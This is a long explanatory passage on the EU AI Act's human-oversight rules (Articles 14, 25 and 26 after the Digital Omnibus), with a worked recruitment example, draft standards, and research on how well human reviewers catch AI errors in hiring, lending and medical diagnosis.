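A supplier that refuses to share information will most likely cite trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3, although paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. The intended reference was probably to paragraph 4. Recital 88 also says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. This protection is stronger for source code and model weights than for basic facts about errors, which a supplier can usually describe without revealing how the component works.

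Schnurr suggests confidentiality agreements for sensitive test results, and a trusted third party for information that the supplier will not show the provider. The third party could check the supplier's data sources and report only its conclusion. Schnurr also considers sending the information directly to the authorities, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently offers no independent legal basis for this.

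The provider can fill some gaps by testing the finished system. The recruitment company can measure accuracy, compare results between groups of applicants and try out badly formatted CVs without knowing how the model works. But it cannot find out where the training data came from by testing, and it is unclear whether it has to know. Under the amended Article 10(6), systems developed without training a model have to meet the data rules only for their testing data. A company that rents a finished model could argue that this applies to it because it trains nothing, but an authority could reply that the system still depends on a trained model.

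The company can complain to the Commission's AI Office under Article 89 if the missing information concerns a general-purpose model, and to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 about other infringements. But the new fines may not apply to every supplier, because they cover "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only sells data or ordinary software components. A provider that depends on such a company should secure the information before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. If it can neither get enough information nor make up for the gap by testing, it has to replace the component or keep the system off the market.

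### Guidance and model contract terms

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published its planned guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain the three ways to become a provider in more detail, or the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 calls for. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend free, voluntary model contract terms, but it does not appear to have issued any. Companies that sign long supply contracts before this guidance is available could include a clause that lets either side reopen the terms on information and assistance afterwards.

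## What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to do so. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 14 or Article 26. The European Union's list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, so Articles 12 and 13, on logs and instructions, also keep their 2024 wording. But a new Article 2(13) may reduce the provider's duties for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection, and that law may then apply in place of parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. A maker of medical devices might therefore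 follow its own sector's rules on oversight. A hospital using the device would keep all its duties under Article 26, which is outside that range.

There is little official guidance on either article. As of early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have published its planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements. A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft.

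### The design duty in Article 14

Paragraph 1, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Testing before release therefore cannot replace oversight during use. Because the duty concerns design, a provider can breach it before any customer uses the system. If the recruitment product rejected low-scoring applicants overnight and showed recruiters only the rest, nobody could oversee the rejections.

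Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider therefore cannot offer a human reviewer as a substitute for an accurate model. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a hurried recruiter might approve a list without reading it, so it has to design for that recruiter as well as for a careful one.

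Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A recruiter who reads a ranked list has time to correct it, but an agent that sends invitations by itself needs limits set in advance or a quick way for someone to intervene. The same ranking tool may need little extra oversight when a manager reads all 12 applications for a post, but much more when 6,000 people apply for seasonal work and nobody will open most of the files.

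The provider has to identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service. It may build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as hiding the score until the recruiter has opened the application. It may also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter recheck a share of the rejections.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, highlights recital 73, under which some systems need built-in constraints that they cannot override. An account without permission to reject anyone would be such a constraint for the scheduling agent.

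### The five abilities of an overseer

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not prescribe design features or tests for them. For the recruitment product, they could look like this:

| The overseer can | Design feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A warning when the parser could not read part of a CV, and a list of the qualifications the model handles badly | Add damaged CVs to a normal batch and count how many recruiters report |
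| Remain aware of automation bias | Recruiters record their own view before they see the score | Insert wrong scores and compare recruiters' decisions with those they make without scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note beside each score on what it measures and which facts affected it most | Ask recruiters to explain several scores and check their answers against the instructions |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control for changing an applicant's place, and a one-day delay before rejections go out | Reverse a rejection and check that the scheduler and the outgoing emails follow the new decision |
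| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | One control that pauses the ranking model and the scheduling agent | Press it in the middle of a batch and check that no message goes out and no application disappears |

An assessor should run these tests with people who do the job, at their usual workload. Engineers who built the product already know where it fails, and a recruiter reviewing ten applications will notice things they would miss when reviewing 200.

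The wording on automation bias is weak. It requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, so a banner warning recruiters not to trust the score too much might satisfy it. But paragraph 1 still requires effective oversight, and if recruiters read the banner and then accept every wrong score, the provider has not shown that its design works.

The fourth ability covers several actions. A recruiter disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by substituting another result, and reverses it by undoing what has already happened. Reversal is the hardest to build because a rejected applicant may accept another job the same afternoon, which is why the table includes a one-day delay.

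The stop control must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and what counts as safe depends on the product. In recruitment, the safe state could be that all applications stay in the queue in order of arrival. An insulin pump that stopped delivering insulin could harm the patient, so its safe state might be a fixed background dose.

### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires people to check each result.

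The rule covers any "action or decision". If a stadium lawfully compares visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, both checks must come before it sends a guard to question someone, because sending the guard is already an action. The rule does not apply to a turnstile that only confirms that a visitor is the person named on a season ticket, because the Act treats that as verification rather than remote identification.

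Article 14 does not explain what "separately" means. Under Recital 73, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic records of the two checks in the system's logs could be enough. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree, so the safer design hides the first answer until both have decided. An assessor could test the safeguard by trying to release an alert with one confirmation, or with two from the same person, and then entering pairs of photographs that do not match.

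The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so the system must let someone disregard a match.

Article 26(10) adds safeguards when police run recorded footage through such a system. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

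One objection to the exception is that it covers the areas where a false match does most harm. A false police match may lead to an arrest, while a mistaken banned-fan alert may spoil someone's afternoon. The best argument for the exception is urgency, for example when officers are looking for a kidnapped child and only one trained reviewer is on duty. But urgency would better justify a law limited to urgent cases than one that exempts all police use.

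### What deployers have to do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a hospital uses the recruitment product to hire nurses, the recruiter should understand nursing qualifications and have practised with the tool. Authority means that the recruiter can shortlist an applicant whom the model ranked 80th without asking permission. A recruiter has only nominal authority if they must justify every departure from the ranking but never have to justify following it.

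Supporting the people who carry out oversight includes giving them enough time. *TechDispatch human oversight* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, questions the common assumption that human operators can do the task, and recommends sufficient time for review and fair, stable working conditions. A hospital that gave one recruiter a single afternoon to review 400 applications would struggle to show that it had supported that person, even if it had trained them well.

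The Omnibus relaxed a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) did not change, so general AI training may satisfy Article 4 but leave a recruiter unqualified to oversee a ranking tool.

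Deployers' other duties also affect whether oversight works. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, counts two of them as oversight tasks: ensuring that input data under the deployer's control is relevant and representative, and suspending the system when risks arise. If the hospital uploads only the first page of each CV, a recruiter cannot correct the resulting scores by reviewing them more carefully.

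Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. The applicable definition covers only risks that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. One odd score would not normally require the hospital to stop using the system, but consistently low scores for nurses who trained abroad could. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

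Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of systems with a listed use must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A nurse who knows that software ranked her application can question the result, which gives the hospital another way to find errors.

### Instructions, logs and the impact assessment

Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The instructions must also include the information deployers need to interpret the output and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. The hospital needs to know, for example, that the parser often misreads scanned certificates, and that a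 recruiter should open the original whenever the qualifications field is empty. A general instruction such as "A qualified person should review all results" would give it almost no useful information.

The logs under Article 12 are partly meant to let deployers monitor the system. Deployers must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The draft standard on logging, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, could require longer retention. If a possible harm is irreversible, retention would have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the parser deleted her degree.

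A log of what the system did may not record what its overseer did. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 expressly requires a record of the people who checked a result. Such systems must also log the period of each use, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. The recruitment company would be wise to record when recruiters open an application and when they depart from the ranking, because otherwise neither it nor the hospital can tell whether anyone is overseeing the tool.

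If such a record shows that recruiters depart from the ranking in only 1 percent of cases, the model may be very good or the recruiters may have stopped paying attention. Adding a few deliberately wrong scores to a test batch would help to show which.

Article 27 requires only some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital would have to assess the recruitment product, but a private retailer would not. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and what could harm them. It must also explain how it will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

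Deployers will complete this assessment on a standard questionnaire and submit it to the market surveillance authority. The AI Office has drafted the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). The draft follows the order of Article 27(1), and an accompanying notice explains who must do the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Since the Omnibus, a deployer can refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two assessments overlap.

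The questionnaire should show gaps in the instructions early. If the hospital cannot use the instructions to explain how it will oversee the tool, it can demand better ones before the tool ranks anyone.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft standard, outlines an approach to Article 14 in which the provider identifies risk scenarios, considers how quickly someone would have to react, and selects and documents measures. Separate clauses cover overloaded overseers and cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

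The draft divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the recruitment product, these could mean checking last week's rejections, opening a CV when the parser reports a problem, and watching the queue while the model runs. The time available to react should limit the choice, because retrospective review cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Retrospective review may not be enough on its own for a particular system, even though the draft lists it as a category.

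Other clauses of the draft closely match Article 14(4) and (5). The draft covers awareness of automation bias and testing for it separately, and has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical means to block unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other. These headings suggest that a warning banner would not be enough, but how much testing a provider must do depends on the detailed requirements, which may still change.

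DIN records that the public enquiry in Germany on the oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026. The European standards bodies still have to address the comments and approve a final text, and the Commission must then cite it in the Official Journal. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, which was at the enquiry stage by May 2026. If the oversight standard takes as long, providers will have only a few months to apply it before December 2027.

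DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A deployer can use ideas from it, but following it won't necessarily prove compliance with Article 26.

Older guidance can be confusing because the standards bodies have reorganised the drafts. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers to prEN 18229-1 as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but that number now covers only logging. In March 2026, the entry for Part 3 from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still covered transparency as well as oversight. AESIA offers its recommendations as a stopgap until harmonised standards exist and plans to update them to reflect the Omnibus.

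An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), also gives guidance on human oversight. Following it would create a presumption of compliance only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

### The missing measure of effectiveness

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't say how effective it has to be. It sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no limit on their workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of checking compliance, one of which is a checklist based on Article 14. The checklist is straightforward but may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. For example, a system could have a stop button, a training manual and an override function, and its reviewers could still miss most errors.

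A checklist also has no obvious stopping point, since it could also specify the skills reviewers need or the maximum length of a shift. The paper adds that it is unclear how often an assessor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new one. The alternative, testing whether people catch errors, is more informative but takes more work, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

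Supporters of the Act's approach can reply that no single threshold would suit every system. Missing one in ten errors might be tolerable in a tool that suggests which applications to read first, but not in one that identifies criminal suspects. Article 9 also fills part of the gap by requiring providers to test that a system complies with all the requirements in its section, including Article 14, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The recruitment company might decide that recruiters must notice at least nine of every ten wrong scores in a test batch, and an authority could ask how it chose that figure.

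That reply is sound, but it lets providers choose their own targets, and for most listed uses they also carry out their own conformity assessment. Two companies with nearly identical ranking tools could set very different thresholds. Until a standard provides a minimum, an assessor should check when and why the provider set its threshold, because one chosen after the test results came in provides little evidence about the system.

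In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests drawing on EU data protection law, which already requires "meaningful" human involvement in some automated decisions. Organisations with experience of that rule should find it easier to recognise a reviewer who merely approves what the software proposes. But "meaningful", like "effective", does not set a measurable threshold, so it cannot replace testing.

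Another expert in the same article doubts whether people are always good judges of AI decisions, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. This objection would be decisive if overseers had to assess every output better than the model could, but Article 14 requires less. For example, a recruiter may be no better than the model at predicting job performance but can still notice that the model has scored a CV with half its text missing.

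### The blurred line between provider and deployer

If the hospital's recruiters approve nearly every ranking without reading the applications, the provider can point to a working override control and clear instructions. The hospital can reply that it trained its recruiters and used the product as supplied. Good oversight depends on both of them, but neither article expressly makes either one responsible for the overall result.

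Article 14(3) adds to the problem because it lets the provider meet part of its duty by assigning tasks to the deployer. The recruitment company could state in its instructions that recruiters must read every application in full, even though customers buy the product to avoid doing so.

The Act limits this tactic. Measures left to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and a task that defeats the product's purpose hardly qualifies. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, taking into account the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. The draft standard also has clauses on when the provider may rely on deployers and how much remaining risk it may leave to them.

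Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources to carry out the provider's human oversight measures, but Article 26(1) still requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use. The best reading is that the hospital may choose which recruiter does a check and when, but may not drop the check because it is short of staff.

The division is also defensible in principle because it makes each party responsible for what it controls, such as screen design for the software provider and staffing levels for the hospital. To avoid disputes, the provider can list each oversight measure in its instructions, with who carries it out, how long it takes and what record it leaves. The hospital can then check before buying the product whether it has enough recruiters to use it lawfully.

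## How organisations arrange human review and how well reviewers catch errors

A hospital that buys the recruitment product has to assign the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 to someone. It could have a recruiter open every application, a supervisor watch the queue, or a committee look at the figures twice a year. Organisations call all three arrangements human oversight, but each catches different errors.

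### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who acts | When | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | The recruiter | Before each score takes effect | The score and the application | Accept, change or ignore the score |
| Live monitoring | A supervisor | While the system runs | The queue, error messages and unusual results | Pause the system or step into a case |
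| Review of flagged cases | A specialist | After the system reports low confidence or an applicant complains | The flagged case and the reason for the flag | Decide that case |
| Management control | The HR director or an AI committee | Before purchase and at intervals afterwards | Test results, complaints and trends | Restrict, change or withdraw the system |

Case-by-case review keeps a human "in the loop", while live monitoring keeps one "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, argues that Article 14 means the second, in which an overseer can intervene but is not a necessary step in every decision. This is persuasive up to a point, because a recruiter who approves each list unread is in the loop but oversees nothing, and good monitoring could protect applicants better. But the paper's general rule is too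 strict. Article 14(5) forbids anyone to act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it, which also counts as human oversight under the Act.

Reviewing only flagged cases takes less staff time, but reviewers miss errors in cases that aren't flagged. If the ranking model gives a foreign-trained nurse a low score with high confidence, her application isn't flagged and nobody looks at it. Under management control, a committee can notice that foreign-trained nurses score badly as a group, but only after the hospital has rejected some of them.

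When software supports a professional's decision, the overseer will typically be the person who uses it, according to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. A hospital recruiter, for example, is then expected to spend time checking a tool that the hospital bought to save her time. The alternative is a specialist trained to detect AI failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an account in which either kind of overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly may lack fitting intentions even if she meets the other conditions.

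### What organisations do in practice

The Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, so most of the evidence concerns how organisations already work. Human review is common in hiring, at least nominally. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. This figure does not measure how carefully reviewers assessed the applicants.

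Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who use generative AI to recruit staff (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Nearly all felt in control of hiring decisions, yet many rarely checked what the software produced. One used an AI filter for initial screening and saw no need to double-check which applicants it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15 percent of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. A third put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely read them.

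The software also shaped decisions before anyone applied. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, but described its role as minor. A reviewer who checks each score against an AI-written guide may not question the guide itself.

Several participants had little choice about using AI. One company had made using it an annual goal, and others turned to it because applicants were using AI to send more applications. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills needed to notice a mistake.

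A sample of 22 volunteers cannot show how common these habits are. The researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn to recruit 19 of them, and none worked under EU law. But people tend to make their work sound more careful than it is when they describe it to researchers, so the volunteers' admissions are worth taking seriously.

Interviews with industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) suggest that organisations often adopt AI before setting up management controls, such as AI teams and councils. Some participants wanted the Act to require a dedicated officer, like the data protection officer under EU privacy law. One said employees understood AI poorly because of the rush to adopt it.

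Organisations often have not yet decided who should oversee an AI system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about whether the responsible person is the developer, the recruiter or someone else. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, claims that many companies give the job to someone they already employ, or bring back former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Her article is an opinion piece not based on a survey, but a hospital could easily give the job to an existing employee by adding a line to their job description.

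In a German case study, the Berlin research institute HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable in credit decisions, particularly ambiguous ones. A bank that followed this advice would reserve its reviewers for unusual applicants, but it would need another way to find the ordinary-looking cases that its software gets wrong.

### How draft Annex 22 treats reviewers

Medicines regulators have gone into more detail. Draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which are separate from the AI Act. The European Commission and an international body of medicines inspectorates consulted on it from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari described it in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article for Pharmaceutical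 Online.

The draft covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For this critical work, manufacturers should use only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out generative AI. For less critical work, they may use generative AI if qualified people are responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

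If a manufacturer has tested a model less because an operator makes decisions with its help, clause 3.3 makes the operator part of the documented process. The manufacturer must describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer must also keep records, and in some cases the operator may have to review or test every output.

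Bhandari interprets this as allowing a company to test the model less if it can show that its people review reliably. He thinks reliable review is harder to show, because most teams have more experience testing software than testing reviewers. The AI Act has no such provision, but the recruitment company could still monitor its reviewers in the same way.

Clause 4.3 requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer must first measure how well its staff do the job. Under clause 9.2, the model could mark low-confidence cases as "undecided" and leave them to a person.

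Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors, as happened at one of Bhandari's clients. The company used AI to classify the risk of manufacturing problems. Each classification looked plausible on its own, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results, they found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

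### Measuring how well a reviewer detects errors

To judge how well a reviewer catches errors, an assessor has to count both the wrong scores she catches and the correct scores she objects to. A recruiter who catches 18 of 20 wrong scores may be very perceptive, or she may object to almost everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight in this way using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise.

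The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Suppose three recruiters each review the same 200 scores, of which 20 are wrong:

| Recruiter | Wrong scores rejected, of 20 | Correct scores rejected, of 180 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 8 | 9 | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |
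| Suspicious | 18 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Discerning | 16 | 18 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who guesses scores zero. The trusting and suspicious recruiters are about equally good at recognising a wrong score, but the suspicious one catches more than twice as many by objecting more readily. Telling the trusting recruiter to be more critical would raise her hit rate, but also her false-alarm rate unless she learned to recognise errors better.

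How readily a reviewer should object to a score depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong score does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, she should object whenever she thinks the score has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because a test that counts only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious. It also addresses the case of a reviewer who catches all five errors in a short test, giving a hit rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, giving 5.5 out of 6, or about 92 percent.

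A reviewer can also reject a wrong output for a bad reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, therefore records whether the overseer names the rule the output broke. An assessor could check recruiters' reasons in the same way, since a recruiter who rejects a wrong score because she dislikes the CV's layout has not found the error.

Researchers define hit and false-alarm rates differently, so published figures may not be comparable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, so a high false-alarm rate in that paper is a sign of too much trust in the advice.

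### Experiments with hiring and lending decisions

The largest experiment close to the Act's subject comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 consecutive choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

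The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first decided alone, the second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same limited extent. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades higher than another, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who saw its recommendations favoured men and were harder on Italians. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias.

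Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were generally too reluctant to follow AI. For most of them, always following the AI, whether fair or discriminatory, would have paid better than deciding for themselves. Their caution did not amount to oversight, because they were as cautious with the fair system as with the discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, goes further in its summary of the project and suggests that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

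The experiment's design favours that result in one respect, because the professionals were paid for picking applicants who would perform well, not for preventing discrimination. A reviewer with an explicit duty to look for unfair scores might do better. But many recruiters have much the same incentives as these professionals, so the finding is relevant to ordinary hiring.

Wilson and colleagues found much stronger deference. In their experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. Names and club memberships on the CVs indicated the applicants' race. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90 percent of the time. Even those who thought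 poorly of the recommendations were sometimes influenced.

Reviewers in both experiments passed on some of the AI's bias and did not reliably filter it out. Differences in design may explain why the results seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues made the competing candidates about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to depart from the recommendations. Surati and colleagues note that these participants were also not HR professionals. The Commission's researchers gave professionals applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and told them what the AI preferred.

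### Trials with doctors and language models

Most of the recent trials with language models have involved doctors. Errors are easier to count in diagnosis than in hiring because a diagnosis usually has a correct answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

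When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases. In the other 17, the physician gave it up despite having just been asked to examine the evidence. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the groups are small and the physicians sorted the cases themselves.

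*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

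The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice. The trial shows that trained doctors did not make up for the errors, but not that the errors left them worse off than working without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that isolates the harm better. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

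Doctors using AI also don't necessarily do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved their treatment decisions, but they took longer. In the third, a 2026 trial, two ways of combining doctors and AI both beat conventional resources, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone. The last comparison matters most for oversight, because a reviewer who doesn't improve the system's accuracy is presumably rejecting about as much good advice as bad.

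Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received an AI-generated assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers could not reliably tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors who received no assessment, and they take this as strong evidence against direct copying. The result suggests that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but the comparison did not test whether they noticed its mistakes.

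### Why reviewers miss errors and what helps

**Automation bias.** The trials with doctors suggest that training alone does not stop people from relying too much on AI. Warnings about particular outputs can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors who had AI training received six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, based on assessments by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

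That is a useful gain, but the doctors may have moved their trust from one AI to three others. If all four models made the same mistake, the light would still be green. The trial also combined two measures, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another common suggestion is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. The physicians in the dermatology study worked this way and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Since all of them answered first, the study can't show whether they would have abandoned more if they had seen the AI's answer from the start. For the recruitment product, the practice also leaves a record of what the recruiter thought before the score could influence her.

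*Beyond AI advice* finds that keeping the human's and the model's judgements independent and combining them afterwards makes the result more accurate. A hospital could average the recruiter's rating with the model's, but someone would still need to see both, because a recruiter who never sees the score cannot override it.

To counter discriminatory recommendations, Wilson and colleagues tried a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. When participants took it before screening CVs, they were 13 percent more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test is inexpensive, but the experiment measured its effect only in the same session.

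*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, points out that an accurate model can make errors more likely to go unnoticed, because people stop expecting them. The experiments may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. In the two trials where researchers planted errors, half of the cases contained one, which is a higher error rate than a commercially viable product would have.

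When errors are rare, a good reviewer's objections can also look unreliable. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 scores are wrong. The discerning recruiter from the table would reject eight of the wrong scores and 99 correct ones. More than nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken, and a manager who looked only at that figure might tell her to object less.

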